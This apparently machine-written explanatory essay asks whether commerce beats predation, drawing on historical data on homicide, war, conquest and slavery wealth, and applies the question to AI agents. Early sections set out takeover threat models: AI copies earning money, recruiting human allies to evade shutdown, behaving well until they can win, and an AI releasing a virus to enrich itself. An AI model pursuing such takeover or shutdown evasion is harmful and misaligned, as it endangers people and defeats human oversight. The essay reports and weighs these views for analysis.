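# Does Trade Beat Conquest? Gentle Commerce, the Decline of Predation, and What They Imply for AI Agents

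## The claim that trade beats conquest, and why it is made about AI

Most people in rich countries make their living by producing and selling things, or by working for someone who does. Few of them live by robbery, and their governments seldom annex neighbouring countries. Economists and political thinkers have long argued from this pattern that a party that wants more wealth will usually do better by trading with others than by taking from them. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply this claim to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps by acting in the world, for example through software, money or contracts. If the claim holds for them, a capable AI agent with goals of its own would have a selfish reason to leave people and their property alone.

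The claim entered the debate about AI as an objection to arguments that AI could defeat humanity. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could win an open conflict with humanity even if none of them were cleverer than a skilled person. He assumes only that a system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. His argument depends on the number of copies that could be run, because training such a system takes far more computation than running it. He estimates, adapting a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead run several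 hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces.

From there, Karnofsky argues, the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, and they might number in the billions. He thinks switching off the servers would not stop the AIs, because they could recruit human allies and use them to rent property beyond the reach of a shutdown. It would not help for rival companies and governments to have their own AIs if the AIs preferred to coordinate with one another.

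Karnofsky's essay is about ability and deliberately sets motive aside, assuming that AIs "for some weird reason" join forces against humanity. His sequel, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, responds to the obvious objection that they would have no reason to. It argues that developers train AI systems by trial and error, rewarding whatever looks good to fallible human judges, so the systems will probably end up with aims that nobody intended. It adds that whatever an AI's aims are, controlling the world and making sure nobody can turn it off would help it achieve them.

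The argument from trade is an objection to the second step. Control of the world might help with almost any aim, but pursuing it could still be a bad choice if an agent can get most of what it wants more easily by other means.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has developed this reply at length in online debates and in essays such as *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He argues that because war destroys things and either side may lose, two parties who want the same resource can usually find a compromise that leaves both better off than fighting would. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained war between rational parties as a failure of bargaining. On this view, a difference in values is not enough to start a war, since people with different values live in the same cities and trade with each other every day.

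Barnett argued in 2024 that trade still beats conquest when one side is far more powerful. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI which enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would not leave a gap for the Earth, even though it would lose very little energy by doing so. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault does not give people $77 just because they want it. Barnett replied that workers get more than $77 from billionaires all the time by working for them. Countries likewise trade with much stronger countries, and some with hardly any army are not invaded. Barnett prefers what he calls the standard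 explanation in social science, that war usually costs more than trade, though generosity is another possible explanation.

Yudkowsky had already covered part of this. He wrote that to sell Arnault a cookie for $77, Arnault must value it at more than $77 and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. The worker's wage likewise depends on the employer being unable to get the same work done for less, and how long that will be true of human workers is an open question.

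The next part of the argument is that AIs will arise inside an existing system of law and property and, unlike animals, can talk to people and make contracts. An AI allowed to own things and sell its labour can take a job and buy what it wants. Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. At roughly human ability, it would risk deactivation if it turned to theft or fraud, and could then make no more paperclips, while a wage would let it buy them steadily. He concludes that the law should let AIs own property and make contracts, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the formal case for this reform. AI agents are already entering markets in some fashion. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes a new economic layer in which agents transact faster than people can directly oversee. This makes the setting plausible, but it doesn't show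 whether agents would keep obeying the law once they could safely stop.

Barnett responds to that worry by arguing that AIs would want the law kept for their own sakes. He expects AIs to eventually enforce the law themselves, within a legal system descended from today's. Each AI would need protection from the others. Each would also face obsolescence as newer models arrived, so it would hesitate to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete, much as working people do not vote to strip everyone over 80 of their savings. He also doubts that "all AIs" would form a natural coalition against "all humans", because AIs will differ so much in ability and aims. His critics consider this the weakest part of his argument. They expect AIs that can copy themselves and share what they know to coordinate far better than people do, and they think an AI able to foresee the remaining changes to its society would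 know which precedents it and its allies could safely break.

He says the argument does not cover an AI that values stealing for its own sake, though he thinks such an AI would be rare. He also says it may fail for a single agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs.

Barnett expects people who do not upgrade their minds to hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence, and he has corrected critics, who have often read all this as a forecast that people will stay in charge. He expects the change to be peaceful, which Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, explains would rule out AIs killing people, stealing humanity's wealth or heating the atmosphere until nobody could live in it. He compares the change to the landed aristocracy's loss of dominance during the Industrial Revolution, when many individual aristocrats stayed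 rich or grew richer because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. People in general would live as retired people do now, on property and public income.

Lukas Finnveden, replying to that essay, pointed to a gap in the comparison. The aristocrats lost ground because other people earned wages and saved them. But anyone who can run one AI worker can run a million, and some of those AIs would work for only what it costs to run them, so competition would push AI wages down to that level. If he is right, AIs could not get rich by honest work and would have less to lose by giving it up.

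Later papers extend the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, stress that no sharp line divides powerless agents from agents that could take over the world. Nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, for example, but Microsoft could not easily conquer anyone either. The paper argues that AIs will also pass through this intermediate stage, which will give people time to notice and correct problems. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a more pessimistic assumption, that an AI is misaligned, greedy and stronger than humanity, and finds that whether it trades or steals still depends on its incentives. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI with secure legal standing and ownership of its own hardware would find violent takeover inefficient.

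On the other side, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the hope that people will remain partners of AIs that outdo them at every task. One version of that hope is that AIs will keep depending on something people supply, which would leave people with bargaining power. Two situations therefore need separate treatment. In the first, many AIs of roughly human ability still need people as customers, suppliers, hardware owners or legal sponsors. In the second, later AIs face people who have little to sell them. The paperclip maker with a job belongs to the first situation and the comfortable human retirement to the second, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the other.

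### Predation, commerce and conquest

Predation means gaining wealth by taking it without consent, through theft, extortion, enslavement or conquest. Commerce means gaining wealth by producing things and exchanging them with people who agree to the trade. Conquest is predation in which one organised group takes lasting control of another's territory, people or assets. A street gang does this on a small scale when it drives a rival off a few blocks and collects the protection money there from then on.

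Trade and conquest differ in whether people consent to give up what they have, not in how much harm they suffer. A supermarket that undersells a corner shop until it closes hurts the owner more than a pickpocket could, but it takes nothing from him. Barnett forecasts that humanity will decline through this kind of loss, whereas Karnofsky fears conquest.

The same agent can also trade first and turn to conquest later. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario grow strong largely by commerce. They trade in financial markets, rent servers and pay their human allies, and they mostly behave well until they see a chance to win. A long record of honest dealing would look the same whether or not the agent was waiting for such a chance.

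### Frequency, payoff and cause

The sentence "humans usually grow rich peacefully" combines three claims. The frequency claim is that most dealings between people are peaceful. The payoff claim is that a party earns more from peaceful dealing than it would from predation. The cause claim is that a particular mechanism, such as the police or the fear of losing customers, makes peaceful dealing more profitable.

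Even the relative frequency of trade and war depends on what one counts. In one of Barnett's debates, a critic recalled that only 8 per cent of the past 3,500 years had been without war. Barnett answered that he had meant the usual way people get things from one another, and that many peaceful sales still happen in a year with a war. Both can be right, but neither count would show whether the wars were profitable.

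A guarded shop shows why the claims come apart. Suppose that 99 shoppers in 100 pay for what they take. A jacket costs $50 and is worth $80 to a particular shopper, so buying it leaves him $30 better off. If he steals it and gets away, he is $80 better off; if the guard catches him, he loses the jacket and pays a fine of $500. With a one-in-four chance of capture, theft costs him $65 on average, and he pays at the till. With a one-in-twenty chance, theft gains him $51 on average, and a shopper who cares only about money steals. The two options come out level when the chance of capture is a little under 9 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.)

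The count of 99 in 100 is not enough to forecast what happens on a night when the guard stays at home. The shelves will soon be empty if people paid because of the guard, but little will change if they paid because stealing would shame them. Nor is the count enough to forecast what a new kind of shopper will do if the guard cannot recognise or hold them, even with the guard at the door. Both forecasts require knowing why people were paying and whether that reason still applies.

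Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated the point with Barnett, thought it hardly worth arguing whether people are mostly peaceful or mostly aggressive: "Obviously they're capable of both, in different circumstances." He and Barnett disagree mainly about what keeps people peaceful. Barnett attributes it to self-interest, arguing that people leave a billionaire's fortune alone because a rule that allowed its seizure might next apply to them. Byrnes thinks the cause is a trait of human psychology: nearly everyone badly wants to fit into the surrounding culture, so people seldom search in earnest for a profitable betrayal.

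Self-interest and the wish to fit in could each explain why streets are peaceful, but they lead to different forecasts about AI. If people are peaceful out of self-interest, an AI agent that faces the same incentives should behave much as they do. If they are peaceful because they wish to fit in, peace depends on a human limit, meaning a fact about people that may not be true of an AI agent. Other human limits are having a single body, needing sleep and learning slowly.

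Payoffs can also differ between agents under the same laws. Byrnes imagines an AI that could expect to double its wealth if its human business partners fell ill and died. Unlike a person, the AI could release a virus without any risk of catching it, and it might accept a considerable risk of being discovered.

### The mechanisms in question

Six mechanisms might make peace pay:

- Regular dealing with strangers may soften people's manners and make violence distasteful to them, which is the eighteenth-century thesis of *doux commerce*, or "gentle commerce", that Montesquieu put forward and the economist Albert Hirschman later traced.
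- A party that attacks its customers and suppliers gives up everything it would have earned by trading with them.
- Some wealth is hard to seize, because a conqueror can carry off grain or gold more easily than the knowledge and goodwill of a firm's staff.
- A state with a monopoly on violence, meaning a successful claim that only it may use or license force in its territory, can punish robbers and so make robbery a poor trade.
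- A cheat may lose future business, both with the victim and with everyone who hears the story.
- Where power is roughly equal, nobody can count on winning a fight, and even the stronger side has reason to settle.

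## Whether killing, war and conquest have declined

All six mechanisms would explain a decline in how much people and states take by force. Researchers have looked for that decline in long-run data on homicide rates, deaths in war and seizures of territory. The homicide data go back furthest.

### Homicide

The standard figures come from the criminologist Manuel Eisner. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 local estimates from before the age of national statistics, drawing on more than ninety publications, and joined them to the modern series of ten European countries. A homicide rate is the number of killings a year for every 100,000 inhabitants. A medieval one takes some building. In 1278 the royal judges visiting London recorded 145 killings since the previous visit 25 years earlier, or about six a year. If the city had around 40,000 inhabitants,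 its rate was about 15. (In two of the 145 cases the quarrel had broken out after a game of chess.)

Eisner's average for Europe is 32 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 41 in the fifteenth. It then drops to 19, 11 and 3.2 in the next three centuries, and to 1.4 in the twentieth. The fall came much earlier in some regions than in others, as some of his regional averages show.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
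| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | no data | 56* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1650–1699 | 4 | 9 | 12 | no data |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

*Homicides per 100,000 people a year, from Eisner. An asterisk marks an average of fewer than five estimates.*

England's homicide rate was already well below its medieval level by the late sixteenth century, but usable records are missing from the late fourteenth century to the middle of the sixteenth, so nobody knows when the decline began. In Sweden the rate dropped steeply from about 1620. Sardinia and southern Italy still had annual rates above 20 per 100,000 people in the late eighteenth century. Western Europe's rate reached its lowest known level around 1950, then rose until the early 1990s.

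Eisner discusses errors that could make the decline look smaller or larger than it was. Most of the old estimates rest on court records, and in Amsterdam perhaps as few as one killing in ten brought a suspect to court, so the true early rates may have been higher than he estimates. Many people who once died of their wounds would also survive today. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day, and modern medicine could have saved most of them. That might explain a halving of the rate, but the rate fell to a tenth or a fiftieth of its earlier level. Doctors also did little to improve a wounded person's chances before the late nineteenth century, when most of the fall in northern Europe had already happened.

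Eisner's essay reports that the rich as well as the poor committed violence in medieval Europe. In one rural district of fourteenth-century England, members of the local oligarchy committed about a third of the recorded homicides. The historian who counted them thought that disputes over rights and goods easily turned violent where the state could not settle them. Nobles made up about 4 per cent of the people of Venice and committed 22 per cent of the recorded assaults, though only 4 per cent of the murders. In Sardinia in the late eighteenth century, the nobility killed at the same rate as everyone else, about 37 per 100,000. In Amsterdam, wealthy churchgoers gave up violence after 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. Eisner suggests that elites withdrew from violence faster than other people did, and that they had earlier used it "to seize and defend their interests". If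 he is right, this is direct evidence that the rich changed how they pursued those interests, but he says the pattern rests on "a few scattered studies".

Other historians of crime reject the claim of a longer decline altogether, because they think neither the sources nor the population figures can support it. Oxford's often-quoted rate of 110 killings per 100,000 people a year in the 1340s comes from four years of coroners' records in a town of about 6,000 people. The historian who calculated it had six years of records but left out the first and last because they contained few killings and he took them to be incomplete. Another scholar did much the same for Nuremberg, where he skipped the years without a recorded killing and got rates of 20 to 65. Including the skipped years in which clerks had recorded other crimes lowers the average to about 7.5. In very small towns, even one killing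 can change the rate greatly. The Swedish town of Vadstena had shrunk to some 400 inhabitants when its rate reached 120, which is equivalent to about one killing every two years.

Errors in population estimates also distort homicide rates. One historian put Hertfordshire's population at no more than 12,000 in the late sixteenth century, but later demographic work puts it at about 58,000. The revised estimate lowers the county's homicide rate for the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6. The critics see bias in how such evidence is handled, because scholars who expect a violent Middle Ages tend to trust high counts and explain away low ones.

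These objections weaken the medieval estimates most. The critics accept that lethal violence fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in several places with better records, including parts of England, Stockholm and Frankfurt. So it is fairly safe to say that killing became much rarer in north-western Europe between about 1600 and 1900, whether because states grew stronger or for some other reason. The medieval rate of killing is much less certain, and so is any estimate of how many times higher it was than later rates.

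### War

War is harder to judge, because one or two wars can outweigh all the rest. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that every form of violence he could measure had declined. For war, he relied mostly on the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the decades after 1945 in which the United States and the Soviet Union never went to all-out war, and on the calmer years after the Cold War. His main statistical critics agree that fewer people died in battle after 1945 than before, but disagree with him about whether the world became less warlike or was just lucky.

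The case for luck depends on how war sizes are distributed. They have a fat tail, which means that most wars are small but enormous ones are much more common than they would be if war sizes clustered around an average, as human heights do. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) imagines American heights following the same kind of distribution as war sizes, with the real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would then be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past these people in a line would see many tiny ones in a row and might well conclude that there were no giants left, just as a long period without an enormous war might suggest that such wars had ended.

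The usual formula for such a tail is a power law, in which the probability of a war that kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The probability that a war kills at least x people is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars that pass a threshold ten times as high are only about 3.4 times as rare.

*On the Decline of War* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) shows that the decades without a world war after 1945 could easily have occurred even if the risk of one had not fallen. Its data contain 362 wars from 1816 to 1945, including the two world wars. If every new war has a 0.6 per cent chance, or roughly two in 362, of growing at least as large as the First World War, the chance that none of 200 wars does so is 0.994 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 30 per cent.

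Clauset tested the idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. A large war began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 on. He then simulated many histories by keeping the date each war began and drawing its size at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long as the one since 1940 with as few large wars or fewer. By his calculation, the long peace would have to last roughly another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. If nothing has changed, there is a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

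Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 conflicts since the first century AD. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied widely. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, about half the gaps should last sixty years or more. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no difference between the power laws that fit wars before and after 1945.

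None of this shows that the risk stayed the same. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the record since 1945 fits equally well with the opposite view, that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths have become almost impossible, because no war since then has come close to that size. They also think a test that pools two thousand years of data can easily miss a recent change. If someone tosses a fair coin 500 times and then switches to one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, another 65 tosses will barely change the overall average. They could not check Cirillo and Taleb's results because the two had refused to share their data.

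Spagat and van Weezel did find a change, but only after choosing to include civil wars and to divide battle deaths by world population. With 1945 as the dividing line, the evidence suggested a decline but fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. With 1950 as the dividing line, it often met that standard, largely because the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, which were among the largest wars relative to population, moved to the earlier period. The result is somewhat suspect because it depends so much on a five-year shift in the dividing line.

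Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by population. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that the method rests on the absurd assumption that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. Spagat and van Weezel reply that they want to know how likely an average person is to die in war. Both positions are reasonable, since that likelihood can fall while governments remain as ready to fight as ever. For an argument about whether fighting pays, that readiness matters more, and raw death counts are the better guide to it.

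Better data gave stronger evidence of a decline. Clauset's list counts a nineteenth-century war only if Britain and France recognised both sides as states, so it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. The database covers any war between organised armies with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whoever the armies belonged to. Up to 1950, about 1.34 such wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below one in 10,000. For wars above the median size of about 4,200 deaths, the same method predicts about 40, and there were 28, which would happen by chance about three times in a hundred. Both comparisons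 use the number of wars, without adjusting for population.

The raw counts gave no good evidence of a change for the largest quarter of wars. Spagat and colleagues calculated that their test had little power to detect one, because such large wars are rare. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Conventional wars seem to begin less often than they did before 1950, but nobody knows whether another world war has become less likely.

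Several teams have used a computer to search for the date of a change instead of choosing it in advance. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, reanalysed Clauset's 95 wars and found the clearest break in February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. α was about 1.45 before that date and about 1.93 afterwards, which means that a tenfold larger war went from being about 3 times as rare to more than 8 times as rare. Hjort gives the difference a p-value of 0.007, but he compared the two periods at the date where they differ most, which overstates its significance. A general test for any kind of change was not significant, and his range of plausible dates is very wide.

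The most recent of these studies, *Pi-Change* (2026), dates the breaks to 1913 and 1946. These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers set their method to favour dates near 1914 and 1939 and their data stop in 2007.

Battle deaths may also be the wrong measure of whether war has declined. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died, so battle deaths can fall even if fighting does not. Some wars may even have too few deaths to be included in the data. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is a real part of the decline of war. That is fair if the aim is to measure suffering, but better medical care doesn't change the fact that a government chose to send an army over a border. Counting only battle deaths can also understate the decline, by leaving out many people killed in past wars.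 Tens of millions of people are thought to have died in the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, but the newer database records roughly 100,000 deaths because it includes only soldiers killed in battle.

Nearly all of this statistical work uses data that end between 2003 and 2015, and the years since have been worse. In its June 2026 release, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*) counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen, the most since 1992, were wars, meaning conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and another 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians, especially in Sudan. Fighting between non-state groups,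 such as Mexican drug cartels, killed around 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

Rustad (2026) uses the same programme's data but reports more than 255,000 deaths for the year in *Conflict trends*, an overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Such totals are evidently accurate to within several thousand at best.

The Uppsala count reached a record 65 conflicts in 2025, but a conflict needs only 25 battle deaths to be included, so a border clash adds as much to the total as the war in Ukraine. The year's deaths come to about 3 per 100,000 people alive, whereas the Second World War killed 781 per 100,000 in battle alone over its whole course. Measured by deaths, the long peace has not ended. The evidence that wars begin less often is less secure, because it stops in 2011. Spagat and colleagues thought the war in Ukraine could not undo that pattern by itself, but they acknowledged that the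 slowdown might already have reversed.

### Conquest

Conquest has to be counted separately from war deaths, because a war can kill many people without moving a border, and land can change hands with almost no fighting. Fazal's book *State Death* (2007) starts from the observation that about half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but that countries have rarely disappeared since 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

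Smaller conquests have declined less. Dan Altman, another political scientist, compiled a fuller list of attempted conquests and reported in 2020 that attempts to take part of a country had remained far more common after 1945 than earlier studies had suggested. Before 1945, a conqueror often began a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. More recently, conquerors have usually seized a small area quickly and then tried to avoid a war over it, and they increasingly choose areas with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that states have grown wary of starting wars more than of taking land, which weakens the case that a norm against conquest explains the change.

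Small seizures of land have continued, which matters for the argument that trade beats conquest. If states had stopped taking land because it was no longer worth having, these seizures should have died out along with the large ones. Their survival suggests that states are deterred largely by the losses they expect from a fight, and that they still take land when they expect those losses to be small. This evidence is only suggestive, since a government may want a strip of border or an island for prestige or security and expect no profit from it.

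The baseline is a problem here too, because a list of wars that leaves out the colonial ones makes the nineteenth century look peaceful. Such a list leaves out conquests in particular. The British historian Robert Seeley denied that Britain had conquered India, arguing that India had not been a nation. Counting the colonial wars makes the decline since then steeper.

The Uppsala figures for 2025 cannot update the count of conquests, because they record fighting, not changes in who controls land. The eight conflicts between states include Russia's war in Ukraine, which is plainly a war of conquest, but also the conflict between Iran and Israel, which share no border and were not trying to annex each other. One of the year's clearest conquests took place within Sudan, where a paramilitary alliance captured the city of El Fasher and massacred civilians there, but no international border changed.

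### Deaths, borders and wealth

At best, these series support part of the frequency claim, that people and states use lethal force less often than they once did. They are much weaker evidence about predation, because most of the violence they count was not an attempt to get rich. The typical medieval killing in Eisner's sources arose from a quarrel between two men who knew each other, often after drinking, and homicide fell mainly because such fights became less common. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45 per cent of recorded homicides took place in or just outside a tavern. The disappearance of these fights made towns safer, but it is little evidence of how people there got their money.

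Predation that goes smoothly leaves no trace in any of the three series. A shopkeeper who pays protection money stays alive, and so do most victims of fraud and robbery. Russia took Crimea and its roughly two million inhabitants in 2014 almost without bloodshed, so the seizure barely registers in a count of battle deaths. A planter could live for forty years on the work of enslaved people without committing a recorded homicide, fighting in a war or shifting a border. Deaths are lowest where nobody tries to take anything, but they are also low where the victims have stopped resisting.

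## How much wealth has been made by force

Economic historians have used account books, wills and tax records to estimate how much wealth came from force, including income such as a planter's that homicide and war statistics don't capture. They measure it in two ways. The gross figure is all the income from plunder, conquest or forced labour. The net figure is how much more the takers gained than they would have by putting the same money, ships and men to peaceful use. If a slave trader earned 8 per cent a year on his ship, and honest shipping also paid 8 per cent, his net gain from slavery would be zero, even though the gross figure would include everything he earned from it.

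### Rome, Norman England and the Caribbean

In some societies force was a normal way to get rich. In 167 BC, after defeating Macedon, the Roman general Aemilius Paullus let his soldiers plunder seventy towns in north-western Greece. According to the historian Livy, they enslaved 150,000 people. The war brought in so much treasure that Rome stopped collecting its direct tax on citizens for more than a century. Tenney Frank, who reconstructed the Republic's public accounts in the 1930s, estimated that booty and war indemnities supplied about 43 per cent of the state's income between 200 and 157 BC. Taxes and mines in conquered provinces supplied roughly another 30 per cent. These figures are rough and leave out whatever commanders and soldiers kept for themselves. Julius Caesar went to Gaul deep in debt and came back one of the richest men in Rome. The economist William Baumol's theory of productive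 and unproductive enterprise is an attempt to explain such careers.

Medieval lords mostly inherited their land or received it from a king, but somebody had usually conquered it first. The Domesday survey of 1086 shows that twenty years after the Norman invasion, native English lords held only about 5 per cent of the land. It is harder to say how much of a lord's later income depended on coercion, because the same payment from a peasant could be rent for a field, a fee for protection and the price of being left alone.

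The Caribbean plantations came closest to pure predation. British ships carried over 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807. The historian Trevor Burnard estimated that on the eve of the American Revolution the average white person in Jamaica owned more than thirty times as much as the average white person in the mainland colonies. Enslaved people made up much of that property. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it gave nothing to the people who had been enslaved and paid their owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending.

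### What slavery added to Britain

Historians disagree about whether this wealth also made Britain rich. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from the slave-based Atlantic trade paid for the factories of the Industrial Revolution. His critics replied that the profits were too small. By conventional estimates, slave trading earned about 0.5 per cent of Britain's national income.

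But carrying enslaved people across the ocean was only the first stage of the business. The economic historian Barbara Solow put the profits of slaveholding at about 5 per cent of national income, ten times the profits of the voyages. That looks small as a share of income, but it was equal to roughly 80 per cent of everything Britain invested at home. How much it mattered depends on how much of it the owners invested in Britain, and on what they would have invested without it.

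Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, tried to answer this by comparing places within Britain. They used compensation records from the 1830s to find out where slaveholders lived and how much they owned. A thriving district might have produced both cotton mills and slaveholders, so they looked for a cause of slavery wealth unrelated to local conditions and used the weather at sea. Bad winds lengthened the Atlantic crossing, so water ran out, disease spread and more captives died. Traders who lost money this way were less likely to stay in the business, and their home districts had less slavery wealth generations later.

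Districts whose traders had been luckier with the weather had more slaveholding wealth by 1833, more cotton mills, more manufacturing workers and fewer farm workers. Before Britain entered the slave trade in the 1560s, these districts had not differed significantly from the rest. The link between slaveholding and industry was sometimes direct, as at a large Bristol cotton works where eight of the fifteen founders appear in the compensation records and another was a slaveholder's son.

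Comparing places cannot show how much the whole country gained, since one town's growth may draw workers from another. To estimate the national gain, Heblich and colleagues built a model in which owners invest part of their slavery wealth near home and the extra capital moves workers from farming into industry. The model implies that slavery wealth raised national income by 3.5 per cent, about a decade's growth at the time. Capitalists' income rose by 11 per cent and workers' welfare by 3 per cent, while landowners lost a little under 1 per cent. In the places most involved in slavery, total income rose by more than 40 per cent and capitalists' income more than doubled.

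The model covers the capital that Britons gained from slavery. Joseph Inikori, in *Africans and the Industrial Revolution in England* (2002), gives more weight to trade. He estimates that Africans and their descendants produced about four-fifths of the value of the Americas' exports in the later eighteenth century. On his account, forced labour made the Atlantic trade possible, and that trade gave English industry its raw cotton and its fastest-growing markets. Europe took about 82 per cent of England's exports in 1700. By the end of the century it took 21 per cent, while North America and the West Indies took 57 per cent.

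Inikori's case shows that Britain's trade was closely tied to slavery, but the net gain is harder to work out from it. English manufacturers would have sold some of those goods elsewhere, and by the 1790s many of their American customers lived in an independent country. Still, those customers often paid with money from slave-grown crops. The gross share of British trade that depended on force was therefore much larger than 3.5 per cent, even if the net gain was not.

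### Why loot cannot explain a sixteenfold rise

In *Slavery and Imperialism Did Not Enrich Europe*, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey (2009) argues that no amount of theft could account for the rise in incomes since industrialisation. Income per head in Britain doubled between 1780 and 1860, and in the countries that industrialised it has since reached at least sixteen times its old level. Robert Clive, who conquered Bengal for a trading firm, the East India Company, brought home about £1 million. That was less than 1 per cent of Britain's national income for one year, and at 5 per cent interest it would have yielded about 1/2,300 of national income each year.

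The estimate by Heblich and colleagues fits this argument. It takes twenty successive rises of 3.5 per cent to double an income, and eighty to multiply it by sixteen. Even if slavery had added five times as much as they estimate, a rise of more than thirteenfold would still need explaining.

Even small gains from plunder, though, could have helped set off industrialisation. McCloskey answers that plunder is far older than sustained growth. In a later book with Art Carden, quoted by Mises Wire, she points out that the slave trade along Africa's east coast was about as large as the Atlantic one and did not set off an industrial revolution in Egypt or the Ottoman Empire. Spain and Portugal built vast empires and ended up among the poorest countries in western Europe. This is good evidence that plunder was not sufficient for industrialisation, but weaker evidence that Britain could have industrialised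 first without it. Other countries did industrialise later without colonies, but they could copy British machines.

Some of her other comparisons are weaker evidence. She notes that the incomes of white South Africans grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1917 and 1994, about as fast as incomes in Canada or Ireland, and concludes that oppressing black people did not enrich white people. But taking land and good jobs from black people could have raised white incomes to a higher level without making them grow any faster afterwards. She also reports that forced cultivation in Java supplied up to a third of the Dutch treasury's revenue at times between 1830 and 1870, but that the Dutch later spent the gains on navies and conquest. That makes the empire a poor investment over a century, though forced cultivation was profitable for the treasury at the time.

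"Stealing from poor people is not a good business plan," as McCloskey puts it. (Conquerors of rich industrial countries have sometimes done better.)

Patrick O'Brien, the historian whose calculations McCloskey's side most often cites, reached a similar view by adding up profits. *European Economic Development* (O'Brien 1982) concluded that for Europe's growth "the periphery was peripheral". *Imperialism is not the foundation of economic growth*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, reports his estimate that profits from the periphery could have financed around 15 per cent of Britain's domestic investment in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. McCloskey would discount even that, because she thinks investment followed innovation and did not cause it. The evidence from British districts counts against the strongest form of her view, since places that received more slavery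 wealth industrialised more.

O'Brien has since given overseas trade a larger role. In *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture* (2022), he writes that exports grew from a little over 4 per cent of national product under Elizabeth I to 12 per cent under George III, and that at least half of the extra industrial output between 1688 and 1815 was exported. The navy, funded by customs and excise duties, protected those markets. If that is right, profits from colonies are too narrow a measure of what Britain gained by force, because force also helped it win markets where its merchants then traded peacefully.

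Economists call this the "power and plenty" hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested it in full. Yuchtman, Hutkova and colleagues are digitising 35,000 pages of British trade ledgers to do so (*Power and Plenty?*, 2026). Their tax data already support one link, since taxes on overseas trade contributed more to the growth of the British state than domestic indirect taxes did. They have not yet shown how much military victories increased that trade. Even if victories did increase it, someone had to make the cloth that the navy helped to sell, and capturing a port could not raise output in the way that a better method of making cloth would.

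### Who paid for the British Empire and who gained

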